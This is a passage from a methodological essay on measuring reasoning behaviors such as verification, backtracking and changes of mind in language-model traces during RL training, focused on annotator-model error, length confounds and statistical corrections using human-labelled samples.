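A program first searched each trace for cues such as "wait", "actually" and "instead". If it found one, GPT-4o judged whether the policy had also made a material revision, such as rejecting a hypothesis or switching methods. Traces with both a cue and a revision counted as containing a shift. If there was no cue, or if GPT-4o's answer was invalid or uncertain, the label defaulted to "no shift".

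By this method, 6.31% of traces contained a shift. The published rates imply that about 70% of the shifts came from Rush Hour, which the small model almost never solved. About 3% of mathematics traces contained a shift. Shifts also tended to accompany wrong answers. For the small model in mathematics, 14.4% of traces with a shift reached the right answer, compared with 32.7% of those without one.

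d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also looked for "Aha!" moments, where a policy that had rarely solved a problem or shifted on it at earlier checkpoints did better in traces with a shift. These were rarer still. Prompting the small model to reconsider and try again did help, raising its accuracy in mathematics from 32.2% to 40.6%, but the same prompt lowered Llama's by 4.2 points.

The paper concludes that shifts are rare and do not become more frequent with training. It gives little evidence for the second claim, because its tables combine shift rates across checkpoints and its plots by training step show the accuracy of shifted traces, not their frequency.

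The paper also contains two conflicting sets of rates. For the small model at the highest temperature, one table puts GPT-4o's shift rate at 2.2% in mathematics and 11.4% in Rush Hour, while another gives about 0.3% for both.

Defaulting to "no shift" prevents many false alarms but lowers sensitivity, so d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro reasonably call their estimates conservative. Conservative estimates can still miss a trend. Suppose the true shift rate doubles from 3% to 6% during training, but the policy puts fewer of its shifts into words, so the share with a recognized cue falls from 80% to 40%. The observed rate stays at 2.4%, which hides the increase.

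The default could also create a false rise. If early traces are garbled and GPT-4o is often uncertain about them, the measured early rate will be too low. Publishing the share of defaulted labels at each checkpoint, with the reason for each default, would help readers judge both possibilities.

People read 100 of the small model's mathematics traces without a cue and found no shifts. With a sample of 100, up to about 3% of such traces could still contain one. The program found shifts in only 2.65% of the small model's mathematics traces, so it could have missed about half of all shifts.

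GPT-4o's labels had a kappa of 0.79 with the majority vote of human volunteers, but this comes from only 20 traces, so the 95% interval is about 0.5 to 1. The average kappa between pairs of volunteers was 0.42. The volunteers also used a narrower definition. They were supposed to mark only a switch of method, while GPT-4o could also count a corrected hypothesis.

Twenty traces are too few to compare checkpoints. The only agreement figures for different points in training measure how well labels from five wordings of the GPT-4o prompt match one another. Their average kappa was 0.66 before training and 0.72–0.77 at three later points. But all five wordings require an explicit cue, so their labels could match perfectly and still miss the same shifts.

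One published crossword example shows how a false alarm can arise. The prompt demonstrates how to solve "Shoe liner at home on fish" by rejecting one reading and then writing "Re-evaluate as CHARADES". The same clue appeared in the test, and the policy reproduced much of the demonstration word for word. The trace meets both requirements for a shift, but the policy may not have reconsidered anything. If training changes how often a policy copies such passages, the measured shift rate will change too.

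The study is good evidence that explicit changes of mind were uncommon in these models, but much weaker evidence about the trend over training. The training also had modest effects (the small model's accuracy in mathematics rose only from 31% to 35%, for example), so a longer run could give a different result.

### Telling a false trend from a real one

Once people have labeled a sample from each checkpoint, the most direct test is to compare the human and annotator rates on the same traces. In the invented case, where the true rate stays at 20%, 100 early traces would give a human rate of 20% and an annotator rate of 16%. At the late checkpoint, the rates would be 20% and 30%. The annotator's average error would therefore change from -4 to +10 points, a shift of 14 points with a 95% interval of about 4 to 24, so this sample would be enough to detect the change.

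Comparing sensitivities takes more data. With only 20 positive cases in each sample, the intervals overlap, at about 39–78% early in training and 70–97% late. The average error is therefore the better first test, while sensitivity and specificity help explain what changed. Researchers can later use the same human labels to correct the rates.

Even if a team hides the checkpoint from human labelers, as d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did, the traces' writing style may reveal it. The team can check for this by asking labelers to guess the checkpoint after labeling each trace. Hiding the checkpoint from the annotator model doesn't prevent errors that come from the style itself.

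Paraphrasing can measure annotator errors caused by changes in writing style. A language model rewrites traces from early in training in the style of later ones, keeping every calculation, check and change of approach, and the annotator labels both versions. Because the behavior is the same, any difference in the labels must come from the writing. Researchers should also paraphrase the early traces in their own style, to measure the effect of rewriting alone.

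Suppose the annotator finds verification in 16% of the original early traces, 17% of those paraphrased in their own style and 25% of those paraphrased in the late style. The late style then adds about 8 points, which would explain more than half of a rise from 16% to 30%. Rewriting late traces in the early style should lower their rate similarly. People need to check a sample of the paraphrases, since the rewriting model may add or remove a verification step.

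A team can also calculate how large the annotator's errors would have to be to explain the whole trend, and then check for errors that large. For the same rise from 16% to 30%, suppose people read 100 of the late traces that the annotator labeled as containing the behavior and confirm 90 of the labels. The true late rate is then at least 0.9 × 30%, or about 27%.

If the behavior hadn't become more common, the early rate would also have to be at least 27%. The annotator labeled the behavior in only 16% of early traces, so it would have to have missed it in at least another 11%, which is at least 13% of the traces it left unlabeled. If people read 100 of those unlabeled early traces and find 15 cases, missed cases could explain the whole rise, but if they find only 2, missed cases can't plausibly explain it.

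In the invented case, people would confirm only about 60 of the 100 late labels, so the true late rate would be at least 18%. If the annotator missed the behavior in just 2% of early traces, there would be no rise.

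## Separating behavior from response length

A trend in a behavior can mislead even if every label is right. Traces often get longer during training, and a longer trace has more room for any behavior that can occur anywhere in the text. Both the number of instances per trace and the share of traces with at least one will then rise.

Suppose a policy checks its work 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens on average, and a check is equally likely at any point. The chance that a trace of $L$ thousand tokens contains at least one check is

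$$P = 1 - e^{-0.5L}$$

| Trace length | Average number of checks | Traces with at least one check | Checks per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.5 | 39% | 0.5 |
| 4,000 tokens | 2 | 86% | 0.5 |
| 8,000 tokens | 4 | 98% | 0.5 |

If traces grow from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens and the policy keeps checking at the same rate, the presence rate more than doubles. Presence rates also become less informative as traces get longer. Doubling the rate of checking would raise the presence rate from 39% to 63% in traces of 1,000 tokens, but only from 98% to nearly 100% in traces of 8,000.

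False alarms also accumulate with length. An annotator that wrongly reports one check per 20,000 tokens will report at least one false check in 5% of 1,000-token traces and 18% of 4,000-token traces. This difference is one source of the differential error described in the previous section.

### Length and behavior in ten models

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tracked both response length and behavior while training ten base models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families. Each model trained on about 8,000 math problems and was rewarded only for right answers. GPT-4o read responses to OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, and listed the behaviors it found. The paper reports the share of responses with backtracking, verification, subgoal setting and enumeration (working through the possible cases).

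They also separated the clip ratio, which is the share of responses cut off at the maximum length, from the average stopped length, which covers only responses that ended normally. Average length mixes the two. Suppose 20% of early responses repeat themselves until they reach a limit of 8,000 tokens, and the rest stop at 500. The average is 2,000 tokens. If every later response stops at 800, the average falls to 800 even though normal responses became 60% longer.

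| Model | Length during training | Labeled behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | Rose | Verification and backtracking rose from near 0% to about 50% of responses |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Rose from about 300 to over 1,200 tokens | Verification and enumeration rose three- to fourfold |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rose | Verification and enumeration rose three- to fourfold |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B and 1.5B | Rose | Subgoal setting rose four- to fivefold; verification and enumeration also grew |
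| Qwen-2.5-7B and 32B | Rose slowly | Common from the start, with little change |
| Mistral-7B | High clip ratio and erratic stopped length | Rare throughout |

Most models had a clip ratio below 5%, so runaway text alone did not explain why their responses grew longer. Mistral-7B was the exception, and when the researchers read its responses, they found incoherent text in a mixture of languages. Its average accuracy still rose from 5.3% to 18.6%, mostly because of a gain on grade-school problems, so its training had not failed completely.

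Zeng and colleagues conclude that longer responses don't always come with more self-reflection, and the results for the larger Qwen models support this. But if the share of responses containing self-reflection starts high, it has little room to rise. It could stay flat even if the number of checks per response increased, and the team didn't report that number.

Length alone might also explain some of the increases. If 10% of 300-token responses contain a behavior, and responses become four times as long with no change in the rate per token, the share containing it rises to $1 - 0.9^4 = 34\%$, a 3.4-fold increase. The team found about the same increase for DeepSeek-Math-7B. The comparison is rough because the lengths are averages over six benchmarks and the behavior labels come from one. A keyword search of this model's responses found almost no increase, although the team considers keywords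 a poor measure of behavior.

Length is a much less plausible explanation for the increase in Mistral-Small-24B. If "near 0%" means 2%, reaching 50% at a constant rate per token would require responses 34 times as long. Responses of 400 tokens would have to grow to nearly 14,000, close to the evaluation limit of 16,000. Assuming GPT-4o's labels are reasonably accurate, this model probably did start checking its work more.

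In another experiment, the team fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on short worked solutions before reinforcement learning. The model then reached lower peak rates of verification, backtracking and enumeration than it did without fine-tuning. They take this as a sign that fine-tuning limits exploration. But responses were also shorter with fine-tuning, which alone would lower all three presence rates.

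### Length that comes from the training algorithm

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) found that GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, can lengthen responses for reasons unrelated to checking. GRPO divides each response's contribution to the update by the response's length. If a wrong attempt has an advantage of −0.58, as in the example in the first section, each token gets a penalty of about 0.0012 in a 500-token response but only about 0.0003 in a 2,000-token response. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less strongly than short ones, whatever the extra text contains.

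The team removed this division, along with another adjustment to the advantage, and called the result Dr. GRPO. Wrong answers were much shorter than under ordinary GRPO, and accuracy was similar. The team also found the length division in five open-source implementations of PPO, so it could affect many studies that never mention it. The division doesn't explain the curves from Zeng and colleagues, who had already removed it.

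Liu and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-R1-Zero with its base model, leaving out truncated responses. R1-Zero's right and wrong answers were both about eight times as long as the base model's. The algorithm's bias favors shorter right answers, so it can't fully explain the increase. If the rate per token stayed constant, an eightfold increase in length would raise a presence rate of 10% to 57%. So the team's finding that R1-Zero reflects on its work more often than the base model doesn't show that it reflects more per token.

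### Adjusting for length

The simplest adjustment is to report density, the number of instances per 1,000 tokens. A team has to say how it averages density across traces. If one trace has 1 check in 200 tokens and another has 4 in 8,000, averaging their densities gives 2.75 checks per 1,000 tokens, while dividing total checks by total tokens gives 0.61. The second method gives long traces more weight.

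Density suits behaviors that can occur throughout a trace. It works badly for a policy that checks its final answer exactly once, because the density falls from 1 to 0.25 checks per 1,000 tokens as traces grow from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens. Padding and repetition also lower density by making traces longer.

Another option is to group traces by length and compare those in the same group. The groups need the same token cutoffs at every checkpoint. *RPCBench* (2026), a test of whether models notice faulty premises in requests for recommendations, sorts each model's traces into ten equal-sized groups by length. This accounts for some models being wordier than others, but the longest tenth of one model's traces may be far longer than the longest tenth of another's. Grouping each checkpoint's traces this way would therefore not equalize length between an early and a late checkpoint.

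Question difficulty complicates the comparison. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) grouped clinical questions by the length of a model's reasoning about them. On the questions with longer reasoning, the model also scored worse when it answered without reasoning, which suggests those questions were harder. If traces get longer during training, a 1,000-token trace might be a typical early attempt at a hard question but a typical late attempt at an easy one. Sampling several attempts per question at each checkpoint lets a team compare traces of similar length on the same question. If few traces overlap in length, though, the comparison covers only unusually long early traces and unusually short late ones.

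A team could instead compare only the first 1,000 tokens of every trace, but this would miss many of the model's checks on its own work, and more of them in longer traces. He, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* that reflection and validation become more prominent as a trace progresses.

Regression uses all the traces. If $c_i$ is the number of checks in trace $i$, a Poisson regression with length as the exposure is

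$$\log E[c_i] = \log L_i + a_{q(i)} + b \cdot \text{late}_i$$

Here $L_i$ is the trace's length, $a_{q(i)}$ is a separate baseline for each question, and $\text{late}_i$ is 1 for late traces and 0 for early ones. The ratio of the late rate to the early rate is $e^b$, which would be 1 for traces like those in the first table.

*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) studies which traces reach correct answers. To remove the effect of question difficulty, it takes 16 traces per question, measures each trace's length and the share of it that is review, and subtracts the question's average for each measure.

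The exposure term assumes that a trace twice as long contains twice as many checks. A team can test this by estimating a coefficient for $\log L_i$ instead of fixing it at 1. A coefficient near 0 would mean that the number of checks barely depends on trace length, so dividing by length overcorrects.

None of these methods handles repetitive or truncated text. A policy that writes "let me check that again" 200 times before the system cuts it off could add 200 checks to the total. A program can find such loops and keep only the first copy. Excluding truncated traces is riskier because some are real attempts at hard questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a limit of about 4,000 tokens and a high clip ratio, the share of responses cut off at the limit. Zeng and colleagues found that changes in its average response length mainly followed that ratio. Reporting the share of traces excluded at each checkpoint,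 and the trend with and without them, shows how much excluding them affects the result.

### When checking makes the trace longer

Holding length fixed could remove the effect the study is trying to measure. Checking takes tokens, so a policy that learns to check its work will write longer traces. Zeng and colleagues attribute the changes in length in their own curves to changes in behavior.

Suppose every solution takes 800 tokens and a check adds 200. Early in training, 30% of traces contain one check, and later 60% do. At both stages, every 1,000-token trace contains a check and no 800-token trace does. Comparing traces of the same length across the two stages would therefore show no difference, even though the share of traces with a check doubled.

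Density does better here, rising from 0.35 to 0.65 checks per 1,000 tokens. It captures less of an increase in checks when they make up much of the text. For example, if the number of checks per trace rose from 1 to 10, density would rise only 3.6-fold.

I think it's best to report both the number of checks per problem and the density of checks. The number per problem shows how much checking the policy does before it answers. Density shows whether the policy checks more than its longer traces would explain. If checks per problem quadruple while density stays flat, a team can say that the policy checks its work more on each problem, but not that checking takes up a larger part of its reasoning.

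Researchers can also exclude the text of the checks from the length. In the example above, the rate would rise from 0.3 to 0.6 checks per 800 tokens of other text, which recovers the doubling exactly. This requires the annotator to mark where each check begins and ends, not just quote a few words from it. It also doesn't fully solve the problem, because a check that finds an error leads to more work, which still counts toward the length. To learn the effect of extra text alone, researchers would have to vary it directly, as Gandhi and colleagues did with their placeholder examples.

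### Backtracking comes in bursts

The formula at the start of this section assumes that one check doesn't make another more likely. This assumption seems poor for backtracking. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) studied 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B, with 100 attempts at each of 60 competition problems. The same model, with its reasoning mode turned off, scored each line of a trace for backtracking. Lines above a threshold counted as backtracks, and backtracks no more than 500 words apart belonged to the same burst.

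On the 2024 problems, at moderate thresholds, about 70–73% of backtracks in traces with right answers fell in bursts of two or more, compared with 92–93% in traces with wrong answers. These percentages don't prove that backtracks cluster, because some would fall within 500 words of each other by chance, and the researchers don't compare their results with random placement.

A rough calculation suggests that chance alone doesn't explain how often backtracks occur close together. The traces with right answers had a median length of 5,752 words, and between 4% and 7% of them had no backtrack, which is what a constant rate of about 0.5 backtracks per 1,000 words would produce. At that rate, a backtrack has a 39% chance of having another within 500 words on either side, well below the observed 70–73%. Some of the gap could come from differences between traces, if some have many backtracks and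 others have almost none, but a single constant rate wouldn't describe those traces either.

The same study shows how length can distort a comparison. Traces with wrong answers contained 4.8 bursts on average, versus 1.9 for traces with right answers, but the median wrong trace was 2.6 times as long as the median right one. Dividing the averages by the median lengths gives about 0.32 bursts per 1,000 words for wrong traces and 0.33 for right ones, so the difference mostly disappears.

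A stronger result comes from dividing each trace into 20 equal parts and calculating the share of lines that backtrack in each. In the last part, 21–25% of lines backtracked in wrong traces and 4–5% in right ones. Because these are shares rather than counts, longer traces don't inflate them. The result still depends on Qwen3-8B's labels, which the researchers did not compare with human labels. Wrong traces also come disproportionately from hard problems.

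Bursts change the relation between a behavior's density and its presence in a trace. If backtracks occur 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens but always in groups of four, only 39% of 4,000-token traces contain one, compared with 86% if they occur independently. If a policy begins to spread out its backtracks during training, the share of traces containing one could therefore rise substantially with no change in the total number of backtracks. Reporting the number of separate bursts alongside the number of backtracks would reveal this.

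Second, when a behavior occurs in bursts, an ordinary Poisson regression understates the standard error. If the behavior occurs in groups of four, the true standard error is twice as large. Resampling whole questions, with all their traces, gives a confidence interval that accounts for the bursts.

### Annotators may miss more in long traces

Density also depends on accurate counts, and an annotator model may miss more in a long trace. The best evidence I know of comes from a related task. He et al. collected 1,236 reasoning traces, averaging 4,418 tokens, in which people had marked every section that contained an error. When language models were asked to list those sections, the best reached an F1 score of only 40.8%, and scores were markedly lower on traces of 4,000–7,000 tokens than on traces of 1,000–3,000.

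Models trained to score a trace section by section were less accurate overall, but their accuracy varied less with trace length. This suggests that reading the whole trace at once is part of the difficulty. But long traces probably also come from harder problems, whose errors are harder to spot. Finding an error also takes more skill than recognizing a check. Newer annotator models may handle long text better, so a team should measure the effect of length on its own annotator.

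Liu and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini was especially likely to mislabel self-reflection in long and complex responses, but they give no error rates by length. Their printed example is only a few lines long. In it, a model looks for a multiple of both 3 and 4 below 500, rejects 496 and accepts 492, and GPT-4o-mini labels this as self-reflection.

Suppose the annotator finds 90% of checks in 1,000-token traces and 60% in 4,000-token ones. If the true density is 0.5 at both lengths, the measured density would fall from 0.45 to 0.30, and the policy would seem to check a third less often in the longer traces. The presence rate would fall less, because the annotator needs to find only one check per trace. In a 4,000-token trace with four checks, the chance of missing them all is under 3%.

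Splitting long traces can reduce this problem. He et al. split each trace at blank lines and had GPT-4 group the resulting steps into sections, about 16 per trace, each covering one subtask. For behavior labels, a team could split traces between steps into pieces of about 1,500 tokens, keeping that target size the same at every checkpoint. The annotator would get the question and the earlier text as context, but label only the current piece. A check that crosses a boundary should count only in the piece where it begins.

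If the earlier text is too long, a summary can replace it, provided the summary includes the results the policy has reached so far. If it leaves out an answer, the labeling model could label a later check of that answer as ordinary reasoning.

False alarms still accumulate when traces are split. An annotator that wrongly finds a check in 3% of pieces will do so in 6% of traces with two pieces and 26% of traces with ten. To see whether splitting is worthwhile, a team can label a sample of traces both whole and in pieces. If splitting finds 5% more checks in short traces and 40% more in long ones, either the whole-trace labels miss more as length grows or the split labels contain more false alarms. The team can tell which by reading the extra passages.

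## Correcting rates and trends with a human-labelled sample

A team can use human labels on a random sample of traces both to test the annotator and to correct its rates. Because the sample is random, the annotator's average error on it is an unbiased estimate of its average error on all the traces, however poor the annotator is and whatever causes its mistakes. As in any test of the annotator, the sample has to exclude traces that the team used to tune the prompt, or the correction will probably be too small.

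### Working back from sensitivity and specificity

The oldest method reverses the equation from the section on false trends, which gives the observed rate when the true rate is known. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for imperfect medical tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade answers:

$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

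In the invented example from that section, the true rate stayed at 20% while the observed rate rose from 16% to 30%. The annotator's sensitivity and specificity were 0.60 and 0.95 early in training, and 0.90 and 0.85 late in training. The formula recovers 20% both times:

$$\frac{0.16 + 0.95 - 1}{0.60 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.11}{0.55} = 0.20 \qquad \frac{0.30 + 0.85 - 1}{0.90 + 0.85 - 1} = \frac{0.15}{0.75} = 0.20$$

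This correction works only because it uses each checkpoint's own error rates. If the team used the averages, 0.75 and 0.90, for both checkpoints, the corrected rates would be 9% and 31%, a steeper false rise than the uncorrected rates show.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem when comparing two models' accuracy. Fiedler measures a grader's quality by the denominator of the formula, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 when grading answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 when grading answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. With gaps like this, using one set of error rates for both models could lead to high confidence that the less accurate model is the more accurate one. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them. A training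 study could do the same for each checkpoint.

A small J also magnifies sampling error, because the formula divides by it. Too few human labels can make the correction unreliable too. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity on one dataset from only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

The formula also can't recover cases if the annotator reports none, because an observed rate of zero gives a corrected rate that is zero or negative, whatever the sensitivity. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model that monitored customer transactions found no defects in a batch where people confirmed 23. *Catching One in Five* also warns against mixing units. Its sensitivity of about 0.2 was the share of defect patterns the model caught, but its observed rates were per turn, so it treats its corrected figures as rough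 orders of magnitude.

### Correcting by the average difference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids sensitivity and specificity altogether. In its simplest form, which *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) calls the difference estimator, it takes the annotator's rate on all traces and adds the average difference between the human and machine labels in the sample:

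$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(H_j - M_j)$$

Here $M$ is the annotator's label and $H$ is the human label, each 0 or 1. $N$ is the number of traces, and $n$ is the number that people labeled.

Suppose the annotator labels 10,000 late traces and finds verification in 30% of them. People then label 400 of these traces, chosen at random:

| | Annotator says yes | Annotator says no | Total |
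|---|---|---|---|
| Human says yes | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Human says no | 48 | 272 | 320 |
| Total | 120 | 280 | 400 |

In the sample, the annotator has 48 false positives (12%) and 8 misses (2%), so the average difference is 2% − 12% = −10 points. The corrected rate is 30% − 10% = 20%.

The 400 differences have a variance of 0.14 − 0.10² = 0.13, so the standard error is about $\sqrt{0.13/400}$, or 1.8 points. The human labels alone also give 20%, with a standard error of 2.0 points, so labeling 10,000 traces by machine reduced the standard error by only about a tenth.

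*PPI++* (2023) improves on this by giving the machine labels a weight, $\lambda$:

$$\hat{p}_\lambda = \bar{H}_n + \lambda(\bar{M}_N - \bar{M}_n)$$

Bars denote averages over the human-labeled sample ($n$) or all the traces ($N$). A weight of 1 gives the difference estimator, and a weight of 0 leaves out the annotator's labels. The best weight here is about 0.57, which lowers the standard error to about 1.5 points.

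This weight comes from the table. People found verification in 60% of the traces that the annotator labeled yes and in 3% of those it labeled no, a gap of 57 points. If by chance the annotator's yes traces had made up 33% of the random sample instead of 30%, the rate from its human labels would probably be too high by 0.57 × 3, or 1.7 points, and the formula would subtract that amount.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for yes/no labels this weighting is as precise as possible in large samples, unless the team has other information about the traces. They also prove that the difference estimator is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. By their formula, Rogan–Gladen would have a standard error of about 2.4 points in this example, which is larger than the standard error from using the human labels alone. Rogan–Gladen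 is less precise because it uses the human labels only to estimate the annotator's error rates, and not to estimate directly how common verification is.

The difference estimator also works for counts. If the annotator finds 3.2 checks per trace on average, and people find 0.7 fewer per trace in the sample, the corrected average is 2.5.

### How much precision the machine labels add

The table below gives standard errors in percentage points for four annotators, with a true rate of 20% and 400 human labels. The standard error from the human labels alone is 2.00 in every row.

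| Sensitivity and specificity | Difference estimator, 10,000 machine labels | Best weight, 10,000 machine labels | Best weight, 1 million machine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 and 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 and 0.85 | 1.81 | 1.53 | 1.51 |
| 0.60 and 0.95 | 1.73 | 1.62 | 1.60 |
| 0.80 and 0.75 | 2.30 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

An inaccurate annotator adds little precision however many traces it labels. In the last row, the plain difference estimator is even less precise than the human labels alone. With the best weight and unlimited machine labels, the standard error approaches

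$$SE_{\text{human only}} \times \sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between human and machine labels. For the annotator in the second row, $r$ is about 0.65, so 400 human labels can never be worth more than 700, even if the annotator labels every trace in the training run. Past a few thousand traces, a better annotator or more human labels will help more than further machine labels.

### Comparing two checkpoints

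To measure a trend, the team corrects the rate at each checkpoint using a human-labelled sample from that checkpoint, then subtracts one corrected rate from the other. In the false-trend example, the annotator underestimates the rate by 4 points early in training, so the correction raises it from 16% to 20%.

| Method | Early | Late | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 machine labels per checkpoint | 16% | 30% | +14 points, ±1.2 |
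| 400 human labels per checkpoint | 20% | 20% | 0, ±5.5 |
| Both, with the best weight | 20% | 20% | 0, ±4.4 |

The first interval is the narrowest, but it is far from the true value. It accounts only for error from sampling traces, so more machine labels would narrow it without moving it toward zero. To halve the width of the last interval, the team would need four times as many human labels, or 1,600 per checkpoint.

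*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) advises dividing the human sample by time period if a study will compare periods. The validation protocol in the section on human agreement divides it by checkpoint. A team with 800 labels and 20 checkpoints could put 400 labels on the first checkpoint and 400 on the last, which estimates the total change with a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. Spreading the labels evenly and fitting a straight line raises the standard error to about 3.6 points, but makes the estimate less sensitive to an unusual first or last checkpoint.

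These figures assume that the traces are independent, but several attempts at the same problem are not. If the 400 traces are four attempts at each of 100 problems, and labels within a problem correlate at 0.3, they give about as much information as 210 independent traces. The standard error of the human rate then rises from 2.0 to about 2.8 points. Reading one attempt at each of 400 problems avoids most of this loss for the same amount of work.

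Using the same problems at both checkpoints helps too, because a problem that invites checking probably does so at both, and much of that variation cancels in the subtraction. A bootstrap can account for clustering and pairing together:

1. Draw problems at random with replacement, as many as in the original set. Each one brings all its traces from both checkpoints, with their human and machine labels.
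2. Correct the rate at each checkpoint, using only these traces.
3. Subtract the early rate from the late one.
4. Repeat several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does something similar for a single corrected rate. A classifier judged whether items from different reviewers of the same paper were similar. Each of 10,000 repetitions drew whole papers rather than separate pairs, and also redrew the classifier's sensitivity and specificity because these came from only 164 labeled pairs. *A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap* (2024) adapts the bootstrap to prediction-powered inference, including the choice of weight.

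### Sampling some traces more heavily

So far every trace has had the same chance of a human reading. Design-based supervised learning, from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, removes that restriction and allows a regression on several variables at once. It replaces each trace's label with a corrected value:

$$\tilde{y}_i = g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(H_i - g_i)$$

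Here $g_i$ is a prediction of the human label, based on the annotator's label and anything else the team knows about the trace, such as its length. $R_i$ is 1 if a person labeled the trace and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability the team set for choosing that trace. The method divides the traces into groups and predicts the human labels in each group with a model fitted to the other groups, so that a trace's own human label doesn't affect its prediction.

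Suppose people read 200 of the 3,000 late traces that the annotator labeled yes, and 200 of the 7,000 that it labeled no. Each trace in the second group has a 1 in 35 chance of being read. If the prediction for one of these traces is 0.03 and a person finds verification in it, its corrected value is 0.03 + 35 × 0.97, or about 34. This value makes no sense as a label for one trace, but the trace also represents similar ones that nobody read, and the corrected values average out to the right rate. In this example, dividing the 400 readings equally between the two groups lowers the standard error from 1.53 to 1.35 points.

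The team can then regress the corrected values on the checkpoint, the type of problem or the length of the trace. Egami and colleagues prove that in large samples the estimates and their intervals are valid even if the annotator is badly biased or the predictions are poor. The main condition is that the team knows each trace's probability of being selected for human labelling, and that no probability is zero. This condition fails if reviewers read only the traces that the annotator flagged, or if the team corrects a new checkpoint with labels from older ones. The method also requires the behavior to be the outcome of the regression, so it doesn't cover a study that uses a behavior such as verification to predict right answers.

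In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, uncorrected labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also tested the correction on real classification tasks, with 100 human labels each. The language model was 78% accurate on misinformation, and its uncorrected rate was off by 9 points. Correction removed the bias and gave a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 from human labels alone. The model was 57% accurate on toxicity, and its uncorrected rate was off by 35 points. Correction removed the bias again, but the typical error was 4.9 points, only slightly below the 5.0 from human labels alone.

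### What correction costs

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often machine labels lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. They repeated 37 social science annotation tasks with 18 language models and tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression on human labels and on machine labels, then compared the conclusions. A comparison of two checkpoints has the same structure, with each checkpoint's traces as one group of texts.

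The reported error risk was 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. This is the average of the risk of finding a difference that the human labels don't support and the risk of missing or reversing one that they do. With GPT-4o's labels, 26% of the hypotheses that had no significant difference under the human labels gained one. Of the hypotheses that did have a significant difference, 32% lost it and 4% changed direction. Accurate labels reduced the risk but didn't remove it, and conclusions could still be wrong when human annotators agreed closely or the model passed the alternative annotator test.

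Corrections such as design-based supervised learning brought false findings down to around the expected level, but they increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Some of this increase is unavoidable. In the checkpoint example, a rise of 3 points would be statistically significant without correction, when the interval is ±1.2 points, but not after correction, when it is ±4.4. The uncorrected interval is narrower only because it ignores the annotator's errors, so using it leads to more false findings as well as more detections of real changes.

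On average, using 1,000 human labels and no machine labels gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%. In large samples, combining the two with a well-chosen weight should be at least as precise as using human labels alone, but the methods that Baumann and colleagues tested have to estimate their settings from limited data. Their datasets were also fairly small, so the human sample could make up as much as 70% of the texts, which left machine labels little to add. Machine labels could help more in a training run with hundreds of thousands of unread traces, provided the annotator is accurate. In either case, it makes sense to report the trend from the human labels alone next to the corrected one.

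### Variation from the choice of annotator

If a team has no human labels, it can at least find out how much its results depend on the annotator model and the prompt. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, separates the sources of variation in an average score. Leaving out the interactions between them, the variance is roughly

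$$\text{Var} \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{trace}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{annotator}}}{M}$$

for $N$ traces, $V$ versions of the prompt and $M$ annotator models. More traces reduce only the first term. If annotator models typically differ by 5 points in the rates they report, a rate from one of them has a standard error of about 5 points whether it labels 10,000 traces or a million. Averaging three annotators lowers it to about 2.9.

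Messing had three models judge the safety of 141 responses. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and differences in how the judges ranked particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%, but differences in how wording affected each judge accounted for a further 12.4%. In the safety data and a second application to political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53–70% too small. On a dataset of votes between pairs of chatbot responses, 95% confidence intervals contained the target only 78% of the time with 2,000 comparisons, but more often with 100.

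Baumann and colleagues also found that prompt wording explained little of the risk of a wrong conclusion. But by searching for the most favorable combination of model and prompt, they could produce a statistically significant result for 94% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference. A team that tries several annotators should therefore report the trend from each one.

Messing's method can't detect a mistake that all the annotators share, and averaging across them won't remove it. A human-labelled sample corrects the average error of whichever annotator the team uses, so the choice of annotator mainly affects the precision of the corrected estimate.

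### When the human labels are in doubt

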